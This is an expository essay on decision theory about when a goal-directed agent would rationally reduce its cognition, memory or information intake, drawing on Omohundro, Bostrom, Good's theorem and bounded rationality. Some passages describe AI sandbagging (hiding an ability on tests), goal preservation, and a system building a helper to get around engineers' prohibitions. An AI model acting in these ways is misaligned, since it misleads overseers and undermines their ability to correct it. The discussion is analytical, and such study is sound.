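# When a goal-directed agent would rationally shrink its own cognition

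## What would it mean for an agent to shrink its own cognition?

An agent shrinks its own cognition when, to serve its current goals, it reduces what it can work out, how much it thinks, what it remembers or what it observes. This idea conflicts with a well-known argument in artificial intelligence (AI) theory that agents with very different goals will nearly all seek more intelligence and more information. Yet economists, biologists and computer scientists have described many cases in which less cognition seems to help an agent. Thinking and remembering take resources that the agent could use elsewhere. Other agents may treat it better when they can see its limits, and a threat can't influence an agent that never reads it.

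### Agents, utility and learning

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions for their likely effect on some goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applies this description to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, because his argument depends on a system pursuing a goal, however it was built. His main example is a chess-playing robot.

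Expected utility is the usual measure of how well an action serves a goal. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose the chess robot values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. An opening that gives it a 50 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of drawing has an expected utility of 0.6, and the robot should play it unless another opening scores higher. This rule is simple but hard to carry out, and Omohundro (2007) points out in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* that much of AI consists of finding efficient ways to follow it. If the calculations used no resources, an agent would have far less reason to shrink its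 cognition.

The literature also repeatedly uses ideas from game theory and reinforcement learning. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that the actions that earned more reward become more frequent.

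### The argument for cognitive enhancement

An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used this distinction to formulate the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are for an agent to preserve itself, protect its final goals from change, enhance its cognition, develop better technology and acquire more resources.

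He argues for cognitive enhancement because an agent that reasons better tends to make better decisions, which make it more likely to reach its final goals, whatever they are. Much the same argument applies to many kinds of information.

Omohundro (2008) reached a similar conclusion four years earlier in *The basic AI drives*, where he argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. By a "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His reason, given in a conference talk on the paper, is that a system that improves its algorithms or how fast it learns will do better on every later task, so the benefit lasts as long as the system does. He thinks engineers who try to forbid such changes only give the system another problem to solve. For instance, it might build a second system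 to run the computations that it cannot run itself.

Omohundro also argues that irrational behaviour leaves an agent open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and fuel without ending up better off by its own preferences. A theorem from economics generalises the example by showing that an agent is open to losses that bring it nothing in return unless it behaves as if it maximises some expected utility. A system that can inspect its own workings therefore has an incentive to find and fix these faults before a rival exploits them, provided the repair does not take too many resources.

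That proviso matters because, although better decisions help with almost any goal, the cognition behind them uses resources, and an agent cannot always hide what it knows or how well it reasons. The general argument leaves out both facts, and Bostrom's exceptions depend largely on them.

### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom begins with whether an agent should repair faults in its own reasoning. A gambler whose probabilities violate the rules of probability theory will accept a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs somewhat incoherent, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom concludes that agents have no general reason to seek improvements that are of no use to them.

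He then describes conditions under which an agent might do without intelligence and knowledge, or prefer to have less of them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little of either itself. If keeping them took no resources, it would be indifferent between keeping and discarding them. But Bostrom adds that knowledge and intelligence can take time and effort to acquire, and can require storage and processing afterwards, so an agent may prefer less of both. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain.

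Some agents have final goals that involve not knowing particular facts. For example, a reader who wants to be surprised by the end of a novel would not benefit from reading the last page first, even if storing the information took almost no resources.

The remaining exceptions depend on other agents, and here Bostrom carries over points from his discussion of why an agent might alter its own final goals. One is strategic commitment. Potential partners may refuse a deal with an agent they do not trust to keep its side, so the agent can gain by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting the partners check this. A visible limit on what the agent can compute or find out might also win their trust. Another exception is signalling. Others who can observe an agent's mind will infer how it is likely to behave, and the agent may adjust what they see. Finally, others may have preferences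 about what the agent knows. For example, a host might prefer that his guests not know what the dinner cost, which gives a guest who wants another invitation a reason not to look it up.

Bostrom says that all these reasons often operate in human life, but he doesn't estimate how often they would operate among artificial agents. He does say that an agent with open-ended goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would have a very strong incentive to enhance its cognition. His list shows that exceptions are possible, but not how large they are or whether they would lead an agent to cut an ability it already has.

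### Capacity, effort, memory and information

"Less intelligence and less knowledge" can describe several different changes. Capacity is what an agent is able to work out, whether or not it uses the ability on a given occasion. Effort is the computation it spends on one decision. Memory is what it retains from the past, and information intake is what it observes, reads or keeps available when it decides. An agent can reduce any of these for a while or for good, as Omohundro's chess robot might:

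| What the robot reduces | A reversible cut | A permanent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | It switches off half its processors | It deletes its best search algorithm and keeps no copy |
| Effort | It moves after one second instead of sixty | It installs a one-second limit that it cannot lift |
| Memory | It moves old games to an archive | It erases them |
| Information intake | It leaves a file on its opponent unread | It destroys the only copy of the file unread |

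A reversible cut is safer when the agent is only saving resources, because the agent can undo it if circumstances change. A permanent cut can be useful when the agent needs others to rely on the limit. An opponent who knows that the robot can lift its one-second limit at any moment has little reason to rely on it.

Capacity and effort are easy to confuse because a low score can come from a shortage of either. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, review several competing definitions of effort, one of which fits this distinction. On that account, the task and the person's capacity set the limit on performance, and effort helps determine how close to that limit the person performs. Their example is a cyclist who can average 300 watts for an hour and needs 270 to win a race. How much power she produces also depends on her effort. Hack and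 colleagues warn that a person's true capacity is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish because it changes with learning and fatigue. It is similarly hard to tell whether an animal or a program that does badly has lost an ability or is not using it.

Cuts to memory can go together with gains elsewhere. A memory, on the account in Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, has the sole purpose of helping a system to make better decisions later. What it learned about tigers may save its life and deserves full storage. The system might compress a less useful memory, merge it with others, or drop it altogether. Behind this lies what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. Suppose a system must divide a fixed amount of space *S* between two programs, and that more space makes each of them run faster, with diminishing returns. If the first program gets *s* and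 the running times are T₁ and T₂, total time is lowest where

T₁′(*s*) = T₂′(*S* − *s*)

At that point one more unit of space would speed up both programs equally. At any other allocation, the system gains by moving space from one program to the other. A system that follows the principle will therefore shrink some parts, perhaps drastically, to enlarge others, and it may become more capable overall. Omohundro's idea of self-improvement includes such cuts, and they do not count against the convergence thesis. An agent that ends up with less in total is a harder case for the thesis.

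Psychologists study reduced information intake as deliberate ignorance, which *Homo Ignorans* defines as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. A later study, *Uncertainty about paternity*, applies the term only when the information is free or nearly so and the person has a personal interest in it, which excludes forgetting and indifference. The study cites the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which opened in 1991 to the people they described. By one estimate, about 40 percent of adult citizens believed they had a file, and more than half of those did not read it. Some feared that the file would name a friend or relative as an informer. The cost of access explains little here, and the reasons people gave belong with Bostrom's exceptions about final goals and about other people.

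### Declining to grow and hiding an ability

An agent can decline to improve itself without giving up any ability it has. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AI systems would have good reason to decline, because a more capable successor would threaten them as highly capable AI threatens humans. He imagines a system that makes paper clips and builds a stronger version of itself with the same objective. If each system's objective counts only the clips that system makes, the first has created a more capable competitor for resources. An agent persuaded by this argument would stay as it is until it knew how to control what it might build or become. It would have no reason to make itself weaker, because that would leave it more exposed to any rival that did improve.

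An agent that hides an ability still has it. A chess player who loses to a beginner on purpose is as skilled after the game as before. The same is true of an AI model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Observers may be unable to tell a hidden ability from a missing one, and if the benefit depends only on what they believe, a convincing pretence works as well as removing the ability. Removing it becomes worth the loss when the pretence would fail, for instance because others can inspect the agent directly.

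### Chosen and selected reductions

The sea squirt larva loses its brain without weighing whether to keep it. The trait spread because ancestors that developed this way left more descendants. In much of the evidence about shrinking cognition, a process outside the agent (natural selection or training) shaped the system to reduce its cognition, and the system need not represent the reasons for doing so. Another example is a program that learns to reason briefly because long reasoning lowered its reward in training. Some cases are mixed, such as a program that decides how long to think about each problem using a rule it learned in training.

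Omohundro illustrates why the difference matters with a bird he once saw. It mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection removes such a fault only from animals that repeatedly meet the situation that exposes it, and the bird's ancestors had never met bumpers. A system that could examine and rewrite itself would also look for faults that might appear in situations it had never met. Similarly, selection can produce a reduction in cognition only after many generations or training runs in which it helped, while an agent that plans ahead could make one without that history because it foresees a benefit.

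When selection reduces the cognition of an animal or a trained program, that is good evidence that the reduction helped in some setting, by the standard that drove the selection (surviving offspring for the animal, reward for the program). Whether an agent with its own goals should copy the reduction depends on how closely those goals match that standard and whether the agent faces similar burdens. For example, an animal has to find food to fuel its brain, while a program with spare hardware may give up almost nothing by keeping an idle skill.

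### Cutting an ability or leaving it idle

Showing that an agent does better when it thinks or knows less is not enough to show that it should shrink. It could often keep the ability and leave it alone. Bostrom makes a parallel point about an agent that considers adopting altruistic final goals because of what the decision would indicate about other agents like it: the agent might get an equivalent result by choosing, at every moment, to act as if it had those goals. A reduction is worth making, then, when

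EU(cut) > EU(keep the ability and do not use it)

with both sides measured by the goals that the agent has now. The last condition rules out cuts that succeed only by changing what counts as success. A robot that damaged its own record of what it was trying to do might afterwards be doing very well by its new standard, and its present self should still refuse the operation. An agent whose final goal is simply to be stupid passes the test at once, but it reveals nothing about agents that want other things.

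The simplest reason for an agent to drop an ability is that maintaining it uses more utility than the ability provides. Suppose maintaining an idle skill reduces the agent's utility by 2 units a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that the agent will need the skill and gain 100 units from it. The skill provides an average of 1 unit a year, less than its upkeep, so the agent should drop it. That conclusion could change depending on how easily the agent could relearn the skill and whether circumstances are likely to make it more useful. The resources the agent spent acquiring the skill shouldn't affect the decision, because dropping it won't recover them.

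Bostrom's other exceptions do not all pass this test. Access to expert advice fails when keeping one's own knowledge has no drawback. A final goal of not knowing something passes easily, since someone who wants not to know how a book ends, but has read the last page, cannot meet that goal by ignoring what it said. Commitment and signalling pass only if others can tell a removed ability from an unused one and would act differently on seeing that it was removed, or if the agent could not trust itself to leave the ability unused.

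An agent that limits its effort by thinking for one second when it could think for sixty keeps the ability to think longer but doesn't use it. For a single decision, the only question is therefore whether the other fifty-nine seconds would have been worth using. If the agent binds itself to a limit it cannot lift, the stricter comparison between losing an ability and keeping it unused applies again. For information, the alternative to leaving a file unread is to read it and then decide as if one had not. An ideal reasoner could always do that when the information is free, so it is hard to see at first how free information could harm such a reasoner.

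## Can free information ever make a decision-maker worse off?

Free information can't lower the expected utility of a decision if the agent and its situation meet certain conditions. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, and philosophers now call the result Good's theorem. For nearly every condition, philosophers, economists and statisticians have since found cases where it fails, and many of these cases involve no opponent.

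### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent must choose between act A, which yields a utility of 10 or 0 with equal chance, and act B, which always yields 4. Without further information, the agent chooses A, which has an expected utility of 5. Now suppose a free test reveals what A will yield. The agent then chooses A if the result is 10 and B if it is 0. The two results are equally likely, so the agent's expected utility with the test is 7. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with the information minus the expected utility of deciding without it, which is 2 in this case.

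A less reliable test is worth less. If the test is right 80 percent of the time, a good result raises the expected utility of A to 8 and a bad result lowers it to 2, so the agent chooses B after a bad result. Its expected utility with the test is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, which makes the test worth 1. If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, a bad result leaves A worth 4, the same as B, and the test is worth nothing. If the test is even weaker, its value stays at zero because the agent will choose A whatever the result.

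The general proof follows the same lines. Let *e* stand for a possible result and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has learned *e*. An agent that decides now must pick one act for all results, and the best it can expect is

max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects

Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)]

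Without looking at the information, the agent's best choice is some act *a*\*. If it looks and sees result *e*, it can still choose *a*\*, so its best act given *e* is at least as good as *a*\* given *e*. Averaging over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, shows that the expected value of looking first is at least as high as that of choosing *a*\* without looking. It is higher whenever some result that might occur would make another act better than *a*\*. Ahmed and Salow compare this with tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income after tax will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

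Others saw this before Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the argument in 1954 and thought it almost obvious, because "the person is free to ignore the observation".

The theorem is about an agent's expected payoff. A test that is right 80 percent of the time will sometimes lead the agent to choose B when A would have yielded 10. The agent will then wish it had not looked, though it could not have known this beforehand.

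### What the proof depends on

The proof requires all of the following:

- Looking uses no resources, and the agent doesn't mind knowing the answer.
- The agent has a single, precise probability for every relevant event, and these probabilities add up in the usual way even over infinitely many possibilities.
- The agent maximises expected utility, both before and after looking.
- The agent is certain that it will update correctly. Its new probability for any claim will be its old probability for that claim given what it has learned, a rule known as conditionalisation. It must also be able to tell exactly which of the possible results it has observed.
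- The agent's preferences stay the same.
- Neither the world nor any other agent reacts to the looking. In a game, for example, rivals may change their moves because they know that the agent is informed.

Skyrms illustrates the last condition with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check.

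### From observation to computation

An agent can also change its beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new. Skyrms showed that the theorem extends to this case if the agent trusts the process, a requirement he calls condition M. For example, if the agent supposes that it will end up giving a claim a probability of 0.7, its present probability for the claim on that supposition must also be 0.7.

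In the example with acts A and B, let *p* be the probability that A pays 10. The agent's best expected utility is 10*p* or 4, whichever is greater, so it is 5 when *p* is 0.5. If further thought will move *p* to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, the agent will then expect 8 or 4, an average of 6, just as it did with the imperfect test. Under Condition M, the agent's possible later probabilities average to its current one. Since the graph of best expected utility against *p* never bends downwards, spreading *p* around its current value can raise the average utility but not lower it.

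Condition M fails when an agent expects its own reasoning to mislead it. Deliberation designed to produce good news violates it, as does the reasoning Ulysses expects to do when he hears the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he believes now that they will still be dangerous.

The thinking must also end in a decision. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and postpone its choice. If it accepts every offer, it will never act, even though each offer looks worth accepting. A time limit solves this problem, so the agent can gain by limiting its thinking even if each step is free.

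Applying the theorem to computation raises a deeper difficulty. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal agent already knows every result it could compute. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, though he couldn't prove it. Skyrms's result avoids the question by assuming that the whole process is free. Few real computations are free, and once each step has a cost, the theorem no longer settles how long an agent should think.

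### Imprecise probabilities

An agent with little evidence may not have a precise probability for every event. Wheeler says he would pay up to €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, and that if he owned one, he might not sell it for less than €90. His probability that Germany will win is therefore a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

He then adds a fair coin and considers the event F, which occurs if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany loses and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, F has a probability of exactly 0.5, because the coin is fair and independent of the match. If the coin lands heads, F occurs only if Germany wins, so its probability widens to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the coin lands tails, F occurs only if Germany loses, which gives the same range. Statisticians call this widening "dilation".

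Suppose the agent can either take a bet that wins €1 if F occurs and loses €1 otherwise, or pay 50 cents to avoid it. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range, a rule called gamma-maximin. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of zero, so the agent takes it. After the agent sees the result, the bet's lowest expected value is a loss of 80 cents, so it pays the 50 cents. Before the toss, it can foresee that it will pay however the coin lands, so by its present standards it does better not to look.

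The best reply is that the decision rule causes the harm. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, compare an agent with imprecise probabilities to a committee whose members each have precise ones. Every member would want the evidence if that member controlled the later decision, but none of them does. Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. An agent that follows this rule is allowed to turn down free evidence but never has to. Each member's favourite response to the evidence remains permitted, and by Good's theorem that member considers it at least as good as not looking.

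This reply only weakens the counterexample. An agent that is permitted to pay to stay ignorant might still do so, and Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how that could be worth the money.

### Infinite lotteries

Jay Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have shown that an agent may also avoid free information if its probabilities do not add up over infinitely many possibilities. Ordinary probability theory requires that they do, but some theorists require it only for finitely many. Probabilities that meet only this weaker requirement are called merely finitely additive. They allow a lottery over all the positive whole numbers in which each number has zero chance of winning.

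For example, suppose a fair coin decides which of two lotteries will produce a number. After heads, the number *n* comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, so 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. After tails, every number has probability zero. Because each number has a positive probability only after heads, the agent will become certain that the coin landed heads whichever number it sees. Before seeing the number, the agent should refuse a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails, because the bet's expected value is −0.5. After seeing the number, it would accept the bet, so it would pay up to 0.5 beforehand to avoid seeing the number.

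Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* quotes Kadane and colleagues asking whether a theory of rational choice should forbid paying to avoid free evidence. If it should, they write, the only suitable theory they know is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior whose probabilities add up over infinite lists. There is also a more practical reply. If the second lottery stops at a million, any number from 20 upwards is evidence for tails, and the theorem holds again. An agent that can tell only finitely many results apart will never meet the problem.

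### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them, while causal decision theory ranks them by what they would bring about. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, an evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

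Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and supposes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer. An evidential agent knows that once it has seen the contents, its choice will no longer be evidence about them, so it will take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Deciding to look is therefore strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. With the same numbers, looking has an expected value of $101,000 and not looking has an expected value of $900,000, so the agent would pay almost $800,000 to keep the box shut.

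Defenders of causal decision theory would say this agent has mistaken a sign of wealth for a cause of it. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal agents, provided the information is free and is only about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking does it no harm.

Free information can also leave causal agents worse off. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes an agent would take if it had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. Someone then offers the agent a note that says which box has the money and is 90 percent likely to be right. The agent is sure to get the dollar if it doesn't read the note, but if it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The post concludes that even for causal agents, the theorem needs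 further independence conditions, including that the probability of each possible result must not depend on whether the agent looks.

Causal decision theory therefore handles the original example but doesn't protect an agent in every case where someone has predicted its behaviour. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, so we can't safely assume that a more capable agent would give up evidential reasoning.

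### Doubts about one's own updating

Neth's objection applies to agents with precise probabilities and ordinary preferences. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly, and Neth argues that no agent should be certain of this. People, for example, ignore base rates and expect a coin to land tails after a run of heads. Any physical agent can malfunction, and Neth includes AI systems among them.

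In an example adapted from his, Ann will see two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After the first toss lands heads, she should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the second, and the same goes for tails. She can bet on the second toss or leave it alone. A small bet wins or loses 1. A large bet wins 2 or loses 10. If she decides before the first toss, she can expect nothing better than zero. If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she will make the small bet on the same side, which is worth 1/3. But she may overreact, become 95 percent confident that the coin will land the same way again, and make the large bet, which by her present standards is worth −2. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, looking at the first toss is worth

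(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7. Ann need never actually make the mistake for this to be true. She only has to think it sufficiently likely.

Neth then proves that any chance of updating incorrectly, however small, makes free information harmful in some possible choice, as long as the errors are unrelated to which act is best. There is always a possible bet whose odds fall between the correct probability and the mistaken one. The agent should refuse this bet but would accept it after making the mistake. He thinks this explains some familiar habits, such as grading essays without knowing the students' names. A teacher who knows that George got an A on his last paper may give that fact too much weight. Neth also notes that one model of how to make AI systems defer to humans relies on the assumption that information never has negative value.

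The proof shows that a harmful choice exists, but not that an agent will often meet one. If Ann thinks she has a 1 percent chance of overreacting, looking is worth 0.31, compared with 0.33 for someone who never errs. An agent that knows about a particular bias might also be able to correct for it.

Ahmed and Salow describe a related problem that arises even if the agent always conditionalises. Suppose it glances at a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and can only judge the hand's position to within one step either way. If the hand points to 53, the agent learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the agent becomes about 67 percent confident that the number is even, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is, and loses. If the number is even, the agent bets on odd for the same reason and also loses. Before looking, the agent could foresee that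 it would lose 60 cents wherever the hand pointed.

One objection is that the agent should be able to work out where the hand is from the fact that it received this evidence and no other. Ahmed and Salow answer that the agent may not know exactly which evidence it received. A second objection is that a glance would leave most of the agent's confidence on the middle position. They agree that looking would then be harmless, and calculate that it can do harm only if each neighbouring position has a probability above 0.25. An agent with an exact record of its sensor readings and a good model of how they relate to the clock would avoid the problem, because each reading would be a distinct result, as Good's proof requires.

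### Preferences that violate expected utility

Some agents do not maximise expected utility in the first place. Ahmed and Salow use a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which a fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100 and four gambles pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
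| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. No agent that maximises expected utility could have both preferences. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other if the number is above 11, and so do gambles 3 and 4. If the number is 11 or lower, the choice between 3 and 4 is identical to the choice between 1 and 2. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires an agent to disregard outcomes that two options share.

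Now suppose that someone with these preferences must choose between gambles 3 and 4, and can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, both gambles pay 1 million. If it isn't, the choice is between a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million and a certain 1 million. If they would then take the chance, looking first in effect gives them gamble 3, although before looking they prefer gamble 4, so they would rather not look. If they would take the certain million instead, they would rather not look when choosing between gambles 1 and 2, for the same reason.

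According to Neth, Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that violating the independence axiom leads agents to reject free information in some situations, and concluded that such violations are irrational. Ahmed and Salow doubt that the conclusion follows. Inconclusive evidence can move an agent further from the truth as well as closer to it. Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably decline to take that chance, so Wakker's argument assumes part of its conclusion. In their tax example, a government that cares about equality across the whole country has good reason not to choose the best regime for each state in isolation.

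### A later self with different preferences

An agent may expect its preferences to change before it acts. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models an agent that repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm its future welfare. The agent can learn the size of the harm for free, but it can't commit its later selves to a choice.

A simple example shows why an agent might not want to learn. Suppose that consuming a product tomorrow would give the agent a pleasure of 4 and later a harm of 6 or 12, with equal probability. Today the agent gives both the pleasure and the harm full weight, so it would prefer not to consume in either case. Tomorrow it will give the later harm only half weight. If it remains ignorant, it will compare the pleasure of 4 with 4.5, half the average harm, and abstain. If it takes a free test today and learns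 that the harm is 6, it will compare 4 with 3 and consume, which is a loss of 2 by today's standards. If it learns that the harm is 12, it will abstain. The test therefore has an expected value of −1 today, and the agent should turn it down.

In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, the agent stops learning at some levels of belief for reasons like these. They found that every equilibrium with such strategic ignorance is better for all the agent's successive selves than the one in which it learns everything. In a review of this work, Brocas and Carrillo (2000) add that strategic ignorance should leave people with systematically biased views of what they stand to gain.

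Today's self would do better to bind tomorrow's self and then learn whatever it liked. Ignorance is a substitute when it can't do that. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their final goals from change suggests that a capable agent would try to gain the ability to bind its future self. But an agent that expects others to change its goals may be unable to stop them, and would then still have a reason to limit what its successor knows.

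### Predicting better from fewer cues

A learner can also predict worse with more information because it has too few past cases to judge how much the information matters. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that this helps to explain why simple rules that ignore most of the available cues can outperform methods that use them all. They relied on a standard result in statistics:

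expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the learner's average prediction would be from the truth if it learned separately from many different samples. Variance is how much its predictions would differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no learner could predict. Ignoring a relevant cue increases bias but reduces variance, because the learner has one less quantity to estimate.

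Suppose a cue with a variance of 1 has a true weight of 0.2 in determining some outcome, and the noise also has a variance of 1. A learner that ignores the cue adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected squared error. A learner that estimates the weight from *n* past cases by least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, has no bias, but the variance of its estimate adds about 1/*n* to the error. With 10 past cases, that is 0.1, so ignoring the cue would be better. The two methods have equal error at 25 cases, and with more data, using the cue is better.

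This result is consistent with Good's theorem, because the learner that does worse does not respond to the cue as the theorem requires. If the learner knows from experience that the weights of such cues average zero and have a variance of 0.04, it should keep the cue and multiply its estimated weight by 0.04/(0.04 + 0.1), or about 0.29. Averaged over many such cues, its added error is about 0.029, which is lower than if it ignored the cue and much lower than if it took the estimate at face value.

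A learner without that background knowledge has a harder problem. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern showed in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that in some prediction tasks with small samples, a Bayesian who starts from a noninformative prior (one meant to favour no particular answer) predicts worse than one who ignores the information. Greater capability reduces the problem if it brings more data or better prior knowledge, but even a very capable agent will sometimes have only a few cases to learn from, particularly in a new field.

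### Which failures would a capable agent keep?

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that survives both of their counterexamples. Under this principle, which they call Conditionality, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent chooses in advance from all the plans for responding to each answer. Since these include doing the same thing whatever the answer, having the choice can't make it worse off. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. It could program a computer to place a bet according to a fact that the agent will never observe. The principle requires only that the agent's preferences form a consistent ranking, which is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility.

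An agent that could hold itself to such a plan would avoid most of the failures above. In Wheeler's example, it could decide to take the bet however the coin landed, and then watch the toss. Someone with Allais's preferences could settle on gamble 4, and today's self could settle on abstaining tomorrow. An evidential agent could look inside the opaque box if it was certain to take only that box afterwards, although it would have to leave the visible $1,000 behind even if the opaque box was empty. In all these cases, the agent avoids information because it can't rely on its later self to carry out the plan it now prefers. An agent that could modify itself would have good reason to fix this, and could then safely accept the information.

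A reader who wants a novel to surprise them has a reason to avoid learning the plot, and an agent has a reason to avoid information if its rivals would react to the mere fact that it had looked. Planning wouldn't remove either reason, however capable the agent became.

An agent also cannot always plan its response in advance. Ann needs to write down only two instructions, one for heads and one for tails, and can then follow them without working out any probabilities. The possible messages in a long file could be too numerous for any agent to list beforehand, so its reader has to rely on updating correctly after reading it. Neth's doubt therefore applies to highly capable agents too, but it matters less as their errors become rarer. An agent with a 1 percent chance of misusing a piece of free information should refuse it only if the loss from misusing it would be more than 99 times the gain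 from using it well.

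## When does thinking cost more than it is worth?

Thinking is not worthwhile when the expected improvement in a decision is worth less than the time, energy or memory the thinking uses. Good's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that information is free. When information and computation use resources, an agent has to decide how long to think about each problem and whether to keep maintaining abilities it seldom uses.

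### From perfect to bounded rationality

Perfect rationality requires an agent always to maximise expected utility. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing it with a standard "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" of real organisms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). He later called this bounded rationality. One of his main ideas was satisficing, which means setting a threshold in advance and taking the first option that meets it.

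The economist Frank Knight thought in 1921 that it was rational "to be irrational, where deliberation and estimation cost more than they are worth". *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller who satisfices by taking the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has three stars and breakfast. The traveller may turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and later take a barely adequate one. Thorstad avoids the paradox by judging the method separately from its result, so the traveller can be right to satisfice even if the booking is poor.

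Satisficing doesn't specify how high an agent should set its standard. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed a more exact criterion. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware can run would have higher expected utility in the environments it will face. In their chess example, a program that calculated the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal even if it often misses the best move.

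Russell and Subramanian also describe three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has exactly 6 seconds, it should use the five-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second costs a fixed amount *c*, they prove that the agent should run the single procedure with the highest

quality − *c* × running time

The seven-second procedure is best when *c* is below 0.1, but all three have negative net value when *c* is above 0.1. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the seven-second procedure has a 30 percent chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.21. The five-second procedure has a 50 percent chance of finishing and an expected value of 0.25, so the agent should prefer it even though its decisions are worse.

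### The value of one more step

An agent working on a problem has to decide whether to keep thinking. Computer scientists call this kind of decision metareasoning. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the act the agent will choose after it, minus the expected utility of the act it would choose now, minus the utility lost by computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full rule, which also counts the utility gained and lost through any further steps the computation leads to. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

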